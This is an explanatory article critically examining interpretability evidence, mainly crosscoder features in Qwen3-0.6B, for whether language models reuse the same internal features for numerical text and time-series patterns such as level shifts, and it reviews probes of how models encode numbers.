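# Whether language models share internal features across numerical text and time-series patterns

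## Numbers, time series and features: what is being asked

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The US Census Bureau's *Seasonal Adjustment Questions and Answers* defines a time series as a sequence of successive measurements at regular intervals, such as every month or every quarter. Text often contains measurements, and a time series can be typed out as text. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have begun to ask whether a language model uses the same internal parts to process both. If a unit in the network is active on a passage about river depths or exchange rates, is it also active when the input is only a list of values that suddenly jumps, and if so, does that mean anything?

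The question came out of forecasting. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 time series written as digit strings and had the models continue them. Neither model had been trained on those series, but their forecasts were about as good as those of purpose-built models, and sometimes better. *Time-LLM* (2023) also leaves the text-trained network unchanged, but adds a separate step that converts each series into a form closer to text.

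Researchers disagree about why, and how much, training on text helps a model forecast numerical series such as electricity demand. Some credit regularities the model learned from language, while others credit the network's architecture or how the numbers are split up. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) argue for the language explanation in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*. Part of their evidence is that feature 1712 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, is active both on lasting jumps in numerical series and on text passages containing many measurements.

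### Tokens, hidden states and features

A program called a tokenizer first cuts a language model's input into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model receives only each token's position in that list. A common word is usually one token, but a number may be split into several irregular chunks. Gruver and colleagues point out that GPT-3's tokenizer splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and that changing one digit can produce a completely different split. LLaMA's tokenizer makes every digit a separate token.

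The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position in the input. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 1,024 numbers. The hidden state at the word "bank" starts out much the same in every sentence, but some layers later it depends on whether the earlier words were about rivers or loans.

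A feature is one learned unit or direction in the hidden states that is active on only some inputs. For example, a feature might be active only on the names of months. The individual numbers in a hidden state seldom correspond to a single concept in this way. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) sets out the usual explanation, which is that a model represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions, so a single neuron is active for several unrelated concepts.

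Researchers use sparse autoencoders to pull the packed features apart. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application of the method to text models. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network with two halves. The encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

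$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

Training pushes the rebuilt $\hat{h}$ towards the original $h$ while keeping nearly every entry of $z$ at zero. Without the pressure towards zeros, the encoder could simply copy its input, because $z$ is longer than $h$. For Qwen3-0.6B, Roger and colleagues built a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that learns jointly from the hidden states of two sources, so that one feature can be active on both. Its $z$ has 4,096 entries, of which only 64 are active at a time. A feature's firing rate is the fraction of inputs on which its activation is non-zero.

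This training does not name the features, so a person labels them afterwards, either by looking at the inputs on which a feature is most active or, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) notes, by intervening on the model along the feature's decoder direction. The first method takes little effort but is much more likely to mislead, because a label based on the ten strongest examples may fit those ten and little else.

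### Probes, ablation and steering

A probe is a simple model trained to read a property off hidden states. In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) generated artificial series with known properties, ran them through two forecasting models, and condensed each layer's hidden states into one vector per series. They then fitted a linear probe to predict a property, such as the size of a jump, from that vector. If the probe also works on series that were not used to fit it, the layer contains the information, but the model may not use it.

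In ablation, the researcher switches off a feature or component and looks at what the model then gets wrong. Roger and colleagues, for instance, set the output of one attention head (a component that carries information from earlier positions to later ones) to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting regularly repeating series. They made the same measurement on series with no repetition, because some components are necessary for all predictions, not just those that involve repetition.

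Steering works the other way around. The researcher adds a chosen direction $d$ to the hidden states, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and observes the output. If $d$ is the direction for the hypothetical months feature, adding it should make month names more likely. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) lists published uses of steering, which include influencing when a model refuses and which source of knowledge it uses.

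### What counts as a level shift

A level shift is a sudden and lasting change in the average value of a series. Pandey and colleagues generate theirs with the formula

$$x_t = \eta_t + \Delta \cdot \mathbf{1}\{t \ge \tau\}$$

where $\eta_t$ is random noise, $\Delta$ is the size of the shift, and the last factor is 0 before time $\tau$ and 1 from then on. Three other patterns are easy to confuse with it, especially for somebody naming a feature from a handful of plots.

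| Pattern | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 2, 2, 2, 2, 10, 10, 10, 10 | the average, at once and for good |
| Spike | 2, 2, 2, 10, 2, 2, 2, 2 | one value, after which the old level returns |
| Trend | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | the average, by a little at every step |
| Change in variance | 5, 7, 5, 7, 2, 10, 2, 10 | the size of the swings, around an unchanged average of 6 |

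*On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (2020) uses "level shift" for a permanent step change and "temporary change" for a jump after which the series later returns to its regular level. A model works on a window of limited length, so the two are the same input if the return comes after the window ends. Real series also mix the patterns, and a jump in level often comes with a change in variance.

### Two ways to put a series into a language model

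With decimal-string input, the series is entered as ordinary text, and one value usually takes up several tokens. Formatting matters a good deal. Gruver and colleagues put commas between time steps and spaces between digits so that GPT-3's tokenizer would give each digit its own token, but the same spaces made LLaMA-2's forecasts worse.

The input keeps the absolute size of the numbers only if the person preparing it doesn't rescale them. Gruver and colleagues rescale the values first, and *In-Context and Few-Shots Learning for Forecasting Time Series Data* (2025) includes a prompt with a series already normalized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with entries like 2.222027459944977.

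The format also works better for some models than for others. When Roger and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B forecast the next value from text, it missed by 213.5 on average, while versions of the same model briefly trained on binned series missed by roughly 25 to 67. So a feature that is active on decimal strings in the original Qwen3-0.6B belongs to a model that forecasts badly from them.

Binned input represents values without digits. *Chronos* (2024) scales the values of a series and sorts them into a fixed number of bins, each of which is one token. Only the size of the network's vocabulary has to change. *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains* (Roger, Legate and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of scaling the values and spacing the bins. One of the two best combinations was z-scoring (subtracting the window's mean, then dividing by its standard deviation) with bins of equal width. The 2026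 study of Qwen3-0.6B uses this combination, with 1,024 bins covering the range from −5 to 5.

Take the level shift from the table: 2, 2, 2, 2, 10, 10, 10, 10. The mean is 6. Every value lies 4 away from it, so the average squared distance is 16 and the standard deviation is 4. The z-scores are therefore (2 − 6)/4 = −1 for the first half and (10 − 6)/4 = +1 for the second. Counting bins from 0, the bin number is

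$$\text{bin}(z) = \left\lfloor \frac{z + 5}{10} \times 1024 \right\rfloor$$

which gives 409.6, rounded down to 409, for −1, and 614.4, rounded down to 614, for +1. The model receives token 409 four times and then token 614 four times.

If the values are in metres, converting them to centimetres gives 200 and 1,000, with mean 600 and standard deviation 400, so the z-scores are still −1 and +1. If they are in degrees Celsius, converting them to Fahrenheit gives 35.6 and 50, with mean 42.8 and standard deviation 7.2, and the tokens are still 409 and 614. Even a rise from 2.00 to 2.01 gives those tokens if nothing else in the window moves. A binned input of this kind keeps the order and timing of the movements and the size of each relative to the spread of its window, but loses the units and absolute size.

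For the same reason, a token has no fixed value. The spike series in the table has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 2.65, so 2 falls in bin 473 and 10 falls in bin 782, whereas 10 was token 614 in the earlier example.

Other scaling rules discard less information. Chronos divides by the mean absolute value and subtracts nothing, which keeps zeros at zero (zero sales, or no solar power at night). Metres and centimetres still give identical results under that rule, but Celsius and Fahrenheit do not. The temperatures above scale to 0.33 and 1.67 in Celsius and to 0.83 and 1.17 in Fahrenheit. *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) also distinguishes between computing the mean and standard deviation afresh for each window and computing them once for a whole dataset. When they are computed for the whole dataset, a window of large values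 remains distinguishable from a window of small ones.

Because the general-purpose time-series model in *MOMENT* (2024) normalizes each series separately, it cannot distinguish two series that differ only by a constant offset. Normalization does preserve a jump partway through a series. Pandey and colleagues did not normalize their artificial level shifts, reasoning that the signal lies in the scale.

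A sentence about a lake 10 metres deep contains a numeral and a unit, a decimal string contains numerals but normally no unit, and a binned time series contains only vocabulary positions. If one feature is active on all three, it can't be because the inputs share a unit or magnitude. The feature may be tracking a pattern of change, or something less interesting.

### Three meanings of "shared"

The weakest claim is that the same feature has non-zero activation on some text and on some time series. Crosscoders are built to find such cases, and firing rates provide the evidence for them. Shared activity alone doesn't explain why the feature is active on either input, or show whether that activity affects the model's output.

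A claim about geometry concerns how hidden states lie relative to one another. For example, three series might contain a small, a medium and a large jump, and three sentences might report a small, a medium and a large rise in rent. The two layouts match if the distances among the series' hidden states are in the same proportions as the distances among the sentences' hidden states. They can match even if the two groups occupy different regions of the space and share no active features. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used score for this, reaches 1 when two layouts agree up to rotation and scaling. However, simple layouts match easily, because anything that runs from small to large can form a line, and lines have similar layouts.

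A causal claim is that one component contributes to the model's predictions on both kinds of input, so that ablating it makes the predictions worse on both. Unlike activity and geometry, this is evidence about what the network does. It can still be overinterpreted, because a head that carries information forward from earlier tokens may be necessary for repetitive series, repetitive prose and many other inputs without representing repetition or any other property that a person would name.

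Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A feature can be active on both text and time series without affecting the model's output on either, and a component can affect the output on both through entirely different features.

### What "encodes a general concept" adds

Here, a general concept is a property, such as "a quantity changed level", that a feature tracks in every format and that the model uses in each. To track the property, a feature must do more than activate on both numerical text and time series. It must respond to the property even when the cues that usually accompany it are missing, and stay inactive when those cues appear without the property.

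Three sentences show the difference between numerals and a level shift. "The reservoir stood at 2 metres until May and has stood at 10 since" describes a level shift with numerals. "The reservoir is 10 metres deep and 2 kilometres long" has the same numerals but no shift. "After the merger the office was twice as loud, and it stayed that way" describes a level shift without numerals. A feature for level shifts should be active on the first and third sentences and on the run of 409s followed by 614s, but inactive on the second sentence. Switching it off should worsen predictions that depend on the shift, in prose as well as in numbers.

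A feature could be active on both measurements and level shifts for several less interesting reasons. The simplest is that it responds to numerals. It would then be active on both reservoir sentences, and probably on any decimal string. This explanation works less well for binned input, which has no digits, unless training on binned series has led the model to treat bin tokens like numbers.

Alternatively, the feature may respond to something that tends to occur with measurements or level shifts. Measurements in text often appear with unit words, comparisons and an encyclopaedic style. Level shifts often come with long runs of near-identical tokens, one large gap between neighbouring token numbers, and a wide spread of values across the window. A feature that tracked runs of repeated tokens would look like a level-shift detector in well-chosen plots, but it might be just as active on a flat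 line or a list of identical table entries.

Alternatively, the feature may respond to several unrelated things. Neurons do this, which is why sparse autoencoders exist, but training them reduces the problem without guaranteeing that it is gone. One of a crosscoder's 4,096 features could be active on measurements in prose for one reason and on jumps in a series for another. The strongest examples would not reveal this, because the passages and the plots would each look coherent as a group, and the person labeling the feature would supply the connection between the two groups.

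## Features found by a dictionary trained on two versions of one model

Roger and colleagues found feature 1712 while comparing the original pretrained Qwen3-0.6B, which they gave time series as decimal strings, with a copy they had finetuned to forecast from binned input. They trained a crosscoder to rebuild the hidden states of both versions from one list of features, often called a dictionary. They ran Wikipedia text through the original model only after this training, and looked for passages on which the same features were active.

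The crosscoder learned its features from numerical series alone. The connection with text depends on its results on a kind of input it was not trained on, and on how the published features were chosen and named.

### One encoder and two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They wanted to follow features across layers and find out which features a model gains or loses in finetuning.

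In their design, every source has its own encoder weights. The crosscoder adds up the encoders' outputs before it sets the weak entries to zero, so two models that receive the same sentence have one list of activations between them:

$$z = f\left(W_e^{A} h^{A} + W_e^{B} h^{B} + b_e\right)$$

Here $h^A$ and $h^B$ are the two models' hidden states on the same input, and $f$ is the step that sets weak entries to zero. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a version that takes the average instead of the sum. Either way, a feature can't be active for one model and inactive for the other on the same input, so researchers look at the decoders to judge whether a feature is shared. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors. Similar lengths mean that the feature contributes about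 equally to rebuilding both models' hidden states, while a length near zero suggests that the corresponding model doesn't use the feature.

Roger and colleagues changed this arrangement. Their crosscoder has a single encoder, which they apply to each version's hidden states separately:

$$z^{P} = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h^{P}), \qquad \hat{h}^{P} = W_d^{P} z^{P}$$

$$z^{F} = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h^{F}), \qquad \hat{h}^{F} = W_d^{F} z^{F}$$

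$P$ stands for the pretrained version and $F$ for the finetuned one. TopK keeps the 64 largest of the 4,096 entries and sets the others to zero. Each of the 28 layers has its own crosscoder, for a total of 114,688 features.

The training data were 3,000 windows of 512 time steps from GiftEval, a large public collection of time series. The pretrained model received each window as decimal strings, and the finetuned model received it as bins. For the decimal strings, the vector for each time step was the average of the hidden states of that value's tokens. The training loss was the sum of the reconstruction errors for the decimal strings and the bins, plus a small term that pushes rarely active features back into use.

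That loss doesn't compare $z^P$ with $z^F$. Shuffling the windows on one side, so that each decimal string sat next to the bins of an unrelated series, would leave the total loss over the dataset unchanged for any given weights. Training therefore doesn't reward a feature for being active on the same series in both formats. It also doesn't reward a feature for contributing the same thing to both reconstructions, since the two decoders are separate. A feature could help rebuild a jump in one format and a run of zeros in the other.

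Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in a crosscoder with a million features, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. For nearly all the shared features, the two decoder vectors pointed in almost the same direction, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that in these cases the finetuned model was using an old concept in a new way. Roger and colleagues do not report how similar the two decoder vectors of feature 1712 are.

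This dictionary is stricter than an ordinary crosscoder in one respect. It must use the same encoder direction to read a feature in both models, while an ordinary crosscoder can use a different direction in each. The constraint is reasonable because the finetuned model began as a copy of the pretrained one. If a feature tracked level shifts in both formats, the shared encoder would be better evidence of reuse than two separately fitted encoders.

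### The four published features

After training, the authors encoded 50,000 windows in both formats and recorded how often each feature was active in each format. They kept the features that were active at least 1% of the time in both and ranked them by the lower of the two rates. For each of the 30 highest-ranked features (the description doesn't specify whether this means 30 per layer or 30 overall), they collected the ten windows and ten text passages with the strongest activation. They drew the passages from 30,000 sequences of 512 tokens in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They published the four features that in their view had the clearest links between series and text, each with three plots and five passages.

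| Feature | Layer | Firing rate, decimal strings | Firing rate, binned input | Firing rate, WikiText | Strongest time series | Strongest text, as the authors describe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1712 | 10 | 50.4% | 41.8% | 14.1% | jumps from a low level to a lasting high one | measurements, unit conversions, numerical comparisons |
| 2469 | 9 | 29.9% | 20.7% | 12.6% | volatile series with abrupt changes in behaviour | tropical cyclones |
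| 3888 | 7 | 18.5% | 26.3% | 10.5% | isolated spikes in steady series | naval battles with exact times |
| 2567 | 8 | 35.9% | 36.8% | 9.4% | missing values | placeholders for unknown words, incomplete references |

In all three plots for feature 1712, the series stays near a low baseline, jumps, and remains on a high plateau. The passages are more varied. They cover how the dates of astronomical transits drift over a 243-year cycle, how traders quote forward premiums on currencies, wages and employment in a town, the electrical resistivity of americium-241, and how many riders per hour an amusement ride called Falcon's Fury can carry. The authors named the feature "quantitative magnitude transitions".

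All five passages for feature 2469 describe tropical weather, mostly storms that form, weaken under wind shear or regain strength. The paper likens these storms to the large swings in the series. In a typical passage for feature 3888, destroyers sight two Italian cruisers at 7:20 and come under fire seven minutes later. According to the paper, the spikes and the battles both involve a sudden event at a precise moment.

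The ten windows that most strongly activate feature 2567 consist entirely of missing values. Two of its text passages are full of the placeholder that WikiText substitutes for rare words. Another introduces an incomplete list of surviving aircraft, and in another the writer notes that the number of children a ruler had with his first wife is unknown.

### Active on the same series, or only about as often

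In the main text, Roger and colleagues say the ranking is based on firing across time series and WikiText. But the formula in their appendix uses two firing rates that both come from time series, and WikiText enters only after the ranking is complete. The formula is the more specific account, so feature 1712's high rank is probably not evidence of a connection with text.

It is also weak evidence of a connection between the two numerical formats. A firing rate gives only the share of windows on which the feature is active, so you can't tell from two rates how many of those windows are the same. If the feature's activity on decimal strings were independent of its activity on bins, it would still be active in both formats on about 21% of the windows (0.504 × 0.418). The published rates for feature 1712 are compatible with everything between the first and last columns here.

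| Share of the 50,000 windows | No overlap | Unrelated activity | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in both formats | 0% | 21.1% | 41.8% |
| Active on decimal strings only | 50.4% | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Active on binned input only | 41.8% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Active in neither | 7.8% | 28.9% | 49.6% |

The ranking formula gives the same score, 41.8%, in all three cases. Roger and colleagues encoded the same windows both ways, so they could have calculated the true figures, but they published only the totals. The overlap may well be above 21%, since the two versions share an ancestor and an encoder. Yet even with the greatest possible overlap, 8.6% of the windows activate the feature when written as decimals but not as bins, although the series and its level shifts are the same. The format must therefore affect when the feature is active.

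The same calculation gives about 6% for feature 2469, 5% for feature 3888 and 13% for feature 2567. Feature 2567 has nearly equal rates in the two formats, as would be expected if it tracked the same property of the series in both. But the rates could also be nearly equal if they came from different windows in each format.

A feature with a rate of 50.4% may still be inactive at most time steps. The paper's definition seems to count a window if the feature is active at any of its 512 time steps. A feature that was active at random on about one time step in 740 would therefore be counted in half of all windows. The feature's activations might be brief responses to jumps, or they might be scattered over unremarkable stretches of data. The three plots show only the very strongest activations, whereas around 25,000 windows activate the feature when the input is decimal strings.

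Ranking by the lower rate also favours features that are active on a large share of windows in both formats. A feature that responded only to rare, dramatic level shifts would therefore rank far down the list, while one that was active on every window, perhaps because it tracked the beginning of the input, would come first.

### Text in an encoder trained on numbers

The text results come from applying the pretrained model and the shared encoder to WikiText. They do not involve the finetuned model, and finetuning had badly damaged that model's ability to predict text. No single model therefore processed text, decimal strings and bins. The comparison of text with decimal strings uses only the pretrained model, while the comparison of text with bins uses both models.

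The encoder was trained on hidden states averaged over the several tokens of a number, but Roger and colleagues report its activations on individual text tokens, most of which are words or parts of words. Its features may not be useful there. One test is to rebuild the text hidden states from the features, put the rebuilt states back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports this test for crosscoders trained on successive stages of a text model's pretraining. The extra loss was mostly below 0.2, and about 0.35 when the stages were far apart. Roger and colleagues publish no such figure for WikiText. If the features rebuild text poorly, they miss much of what the pretrained model represents about a passage.

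Some activity on text was bound to occur, because TopK selects 64 features at every token. A 512-token passage thus produces 32,768 activations, an average of eight for each of the 4,096 features. Feature 1712 is still fairly selective, since it activates in only 14.1% of the passages. This rate is also evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the feature responds to numerals in general. Nearly every Wikipedia passage of that length contains a year or some other number, so a plain numeral detector should be active in far more than one passage in seven. The feature could still be a detector of dense or unusual numbers, or one that responds to numerals weakly and often fails to make the top 64.

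Before encoding, the paper normalized the hidden states for text with statistics computed from text. Without this step, the hidden states of words and of averaged digits might differ so much in position and size that the encoder would respond mainly to that difference. But the normalization changes what a shared activation means. Suppose that along one direction the decimal strings lie between 8 and 12, and the text between −1 and 1. Subtracting each group's midpoint and dividing by half its range maps a decimal string at 12 and a passage at 1 to the same value, 1. An encoder reading that direction would respond equally to both, although the passage is far from all the decimal strings in the model's own hidden states.

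Roger and colleagues found that feature 2567, one of 4,096, is active on both missing values and unknown-word placeholders, after normalizing the two groups separately. This does not establish one of the study's strongest statements, that these inputs "both occupy the same region of representation space", because inputs that share one active feature can differ in almost every other respect.

### Names and passages

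In the name of feature 1712, "transition" fits the plots and "quantitative magnitude" fits most of the passages. To describe one concept, the name would have to identify a property that the jumps and the passages share and other inputs lack. Quantity can't be that property, because every time series consists of quantities and the feature is inactive on about half of the windows. A change of level would qualify, but only the passage on americium-241 comes close to reporting one. The resistivity rises from about 2 to 10 micro-ohm centimetres in 40 hours and levels off at about 16, which is a gradual climb and not a jump. The passage on transits describes a slow drift in dates, and the passage on Falcon's Fury gives a capacity that does not change.

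"Unit conversions" fits even less well, because none of the five printed excerpts for feature 1712 contains one. The only unit conversion in the passages that Roger and colleagues print for the four features (from knots to kilometres per hour) is in an excerpt for feature 3888, which they named after naval battles. Conversions may be common in the longer sequences around the excerpts, or among the five passages they collected and did not print, but no published evidence supports that part of the label.

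Other labels are easy to find. "Rates and comparisons with a reference value" covers four of the five excerpts, since two days per cycle, an annualized percentage and 800 riders per hour are all rates, and the passage on wages compares local employment with an average. This label is no more reliable than the published name, because it also comes from looking for a common theme in the same five excerpts. Their activations range only from 13.7 to 14.1, so the passages ranked just below them probably scored almost as high and might have suggested a different label. The feature is active on 14.1% of the 30,000 sequences, or about 4,200.

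The passages for feature 2469 are much more consistent with one another, but they raise a different problem. The paper reports that, in text, the feature is active only on accounts of tropical cyclones. This can hardly be true of every activation, because a firing rate of 12.6% amounts to almost 3,800 sequences, and an eighth of WikiText is unlikely to be about cyclones. Even if it were true, a general feature for volatile quantities should also be active on stock market panics and a patient's fluctuating temperature, so the more exclusively this one responds to cyclones, the less it looks like such a feature. The resemblance between a jagged plot and the course of a storm is then only a comparison drawn in the paper.

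Similarly, "naval battles" does not describe all five passages for feature 3888, since one concerns an aircraft taking off with a wind that nobody had reported to the crew. Not every passage reports a sudden event either. In the strongest, the battleship King George V is running low on fuel. All five contain a clock time, such as 7:20 or 14:42:43, so a feature that responds to clock times in military and aviation writing would produce the same list.

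The evidence for a shared meaning is strongest for feature 2567. Four of its five passages involve something absent, if placeholders count, and two of those four describe the absence in ordinary words. The feature might instead respond to repetition, because a window of only missing values repeats one input 512 times, and one of the passages is largely a list of identical placeholders. But repetition does not explain the passages about an incomplete list of aircraft and an unknown number of children. It is also unclear what input the finetuned model received for these windows. A window without values has no mean or standard deviation, so it cannot be z-scored, and the paper does not specify which token represents a missing value.

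All four features come from a larger set, and Roger and colleagues picked them because the links were clear. They do not report how many of the other high-ranking features showed no link, or linked a pattern in the series to unrelated text. Without that number, four good examples are hard to interpret. If a sympathetic reader would see some connection in one in ten randomly matched sets of plots and passages, that reader would find about three connections by accident among 30 features. If they examined 30 features in each of the 28 layers, the number would be 84. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and the real one could be much lower, but nothing in the study allows us to estimate it. The later section on testing describes ways to estimate it, such as asking people to match plots and passages without knowing which belong together.

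### The authors' own caution, and what other crosscoder studies check

The study words its claims more strongly in some places than in others. The appendix states that the shared representation behind feature 1712 "encodes" quantitative magnitude and transition, and the conclusion lists magnitude shifts and missingness among the structures that text and time series share. The main text is more cautious, stating that temporal building blocks "may correlate to text semantics". The study also describes the overall transfer from language to forecasting as geometric rather than semantic, which is somewhat at odds with features named after hurricanes and naval battles.

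In their limitations section, they note that all the experiments use one model, one collection of time series and one way of binning, and that they have not verified their account on larger models or other architectures. They add that the crosscoders reveal shared features in the middle layers but do not fully describe what finetuning reuses. Elsewhere they describe the feature analysis as correlational and their causal evidence as preliminary. That evidence comes from a separate experiment, which ablated attention heads and other components that matter for periodic series but did not intervene on any of the four features.

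*Feature Geometry of Language Models Transfer Across Modalities to Time Series*, an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes the same experiments more cautiously. According to the abstract, the features and ablations together "expose candidate transferred primitives". Its only example is the circuit for periodic series, and it does not mention feature 1712. "Candidate" is the better word for feature 1712, because the published evidence shows that the feature is worth testing but it has not yet been tested.

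Three other ICML 2026 abstracts deal with the same kind of transfer from language to forecasting. *Reusable Low-Rank Subspaces Explain Why Cross-Modal Transfer Adapts with Tiny Updates* is about why small weight changes are enough. *Language Pretraining Gives Structured Forecasters a Sequential Prior* compares pretrained with randomly initialized models, and *Forecasting Emerges from Auto-Regressive Pretraining* reports forecasts read directly from the hidden states of text. None of the three mentions the crosscoder features. No other group appears to have published a replication of feature 1712 or a reply to the claims about it.

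A replication could start by changing the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights. Sparse dictionaries trained from different seeds may split the same hidden states into different features. *Crosscoding Through Time* repeats its reconstruction check with three seeds, whereas Roger and colleagues list one seed for all their experiments. It is unknown whether a second run in layer 10 would again produce a feature that combines level shifts with measurements.

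Crosscoder studies have also found that the labels "shared" and "specific to one model" can be artifacts of the training method. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. An older kind of crosscoder labelled thousands of features as exclusive to the chat version, but many of them were also present in the base version. A penalty in the training loss had shrunk their decoder vectors for the base model to zero, or had assigned the same information to other features. A crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, much as Roger and colleagues' does, largely avoided the problem. Minder and colleagues then intervened on the features and measured how far each group closed the gap between the two models' predictions. The labelling error hides features that are shared, so it gives no direct reason to doubt feature 1712, but it does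 show that a crosscoder's labels can be wrong in ways that only an independent measurement reveals.

The result most relevant to feature 1712 concerns a larger model from the same family. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo trained a crosscoder on Qwen3-4B and a version finetuned on mathematics, then selected the features that seemed specific to one of them. The same features reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder from other seeds. They then ablated these features on 100 paired examples and compared the damage with that from ablating random features of matched size. They found no sign that the selected features mattered specifically to the mathematical task.

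They also trained crosscoders on two copies of the same base model. When both copies received identical inputs, none of the 12 crosscoders produced any features that seemed to belong to only one copy. When the copies received different halves of the data, there were 50 to 200 times as many such features as in the real comparison, and they were about as stable across seeds as those in the real comparison. Differences in the data were thus enough to produce many reproducible features that looked meaningful.

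Fujisawa and Kondo studied features that distinguish two models, while Roger and colleagues looked for features that two models share, so the result does not carry over directly. It does imply that finding feature 1712 again with every new seed would establish that the pattern in the hidden states is real, but leave open whether either version of Qwen3-0.6B uses it. Testing that would require ablating the feature in both versions, with random features of similar strength as a control, and Roger and colleagues report no intervention on it.

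## Probes of numbers and magnitudes in text

Roger and colleagues gave feature 1712 a name that begins with "quantitative magnitude". This label would be apt if Qwen3-0.6B had a code for size that stays the same across notations and kinds of measurement. Researchers have looked for such codes in other text models, mostly with probes, and have found a lot of common structure, but most of it identifies the numeral in the text rather than the size of the quantity. For example, "2 minutes" and "120 seconds" contain different numerals but describe the same duration.

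Published accounts describe language models' code for numbers as a circle for each digit, a helix, a set of sine waves or a logarithmic line. More than one of these accounts can be right, because a hidden state with thousands of dimensions can hold several codes at once.

### A circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) starts from the mistakes that models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers and got the sum wrong, it was usually off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers to add, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit. When the model compared two numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171, it was right 94% of the time for pairs that differed in the units and 92% for pairs that differed in the hundreds. If it were comparing positions on a number line, pairs that differed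 in the hundreds should have been much easier.

They therefore trained probes to recover each digit separately. For a digit $t$ in base $b$, the probe's target is a point on a circle:

$$\text{circle}_b(t) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{b}\right]$$

In base 10, the digits are spaced 36° apart on a circle, so 9 is next to 0. Levy and Geva fitted the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on another 200. Averaged over the layers from the third onwards, the probes recovered every digit of 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In bases 9 and 11, where numbers of this size have as many digits, they recovered at most 12% of the numbers. A probe using a single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each whole number, recovered at most 1%.

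Editing these circles also changes the model's output, but not reliably. Reversing a hidden state's component on one digit's circle should move that digit by five, so that 375 becomes 325. Levy and Geva did this to Llama on prompts such as "375 + 0 =", multiplying the reversed component by 19 to strengthen the effect. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. By comparison, the same kind of edit along a linear direction for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva acknowledge that their results leave room for other representations of the same number.

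An appendix contains one of the few direct tests of transfer between formats. The probes, trained only on digits, correctly decoded the words "zero" to "fifty" 68.6% of the time at Llama's best layer, so words and digits evidently share some of this code. However, English number words above twenty spell out their tens and units, so the probes could succeed by decoding digits whether or not the model represents "forty-seven" as a size.

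### The helix, and where 17 lies on it

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted one formula to the whole number. They used GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and mostly the numbers from 0 to 99. The hidden state for a number $a$ is approximately

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{T}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

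with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. $B(a)$ contains nine values, and the matrix $C$, which they found by linear regression, places those values in the hidden state. A point that moves steadily forward while going round a circle traces a helix. This one goes round four circles at different speeds.

For $a = 17$ and a period of 10, the point has made 1.7 turns. The whole turn makes no difference, and the remaining 0.7 of a turn is 252°, which has a cosine of −0.31 and a sine of −0.95. The other periods work the same way.

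| Component | 17 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17 | 18 | 27 |
| Period 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| Period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Period 100 | (0.48, 0.88) | (0.43, 0.90) | (−0.13, 0.99) |

The period-10 circle is the same as Levy and Geva's circle for the units digit. Their circle for the tens digit has no exact counterpart, because it stays at 36° for every number from 10 to 19, while the period-100 circle advances by 3.6° with each number.

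The numbers 17 and 27 have identical values on the three short-period components, while 17 and 18 differ on all three. This helps with addition, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers. It is of little use for detecting level shifts, because a series that jumps from 17 to 27 and stays there leaves these components unchanged, while ordinary noise between 17 and 18 changes all of them. So if anything in the helix helps a model detect level shifts, it's probably the linear component or the slow circle.

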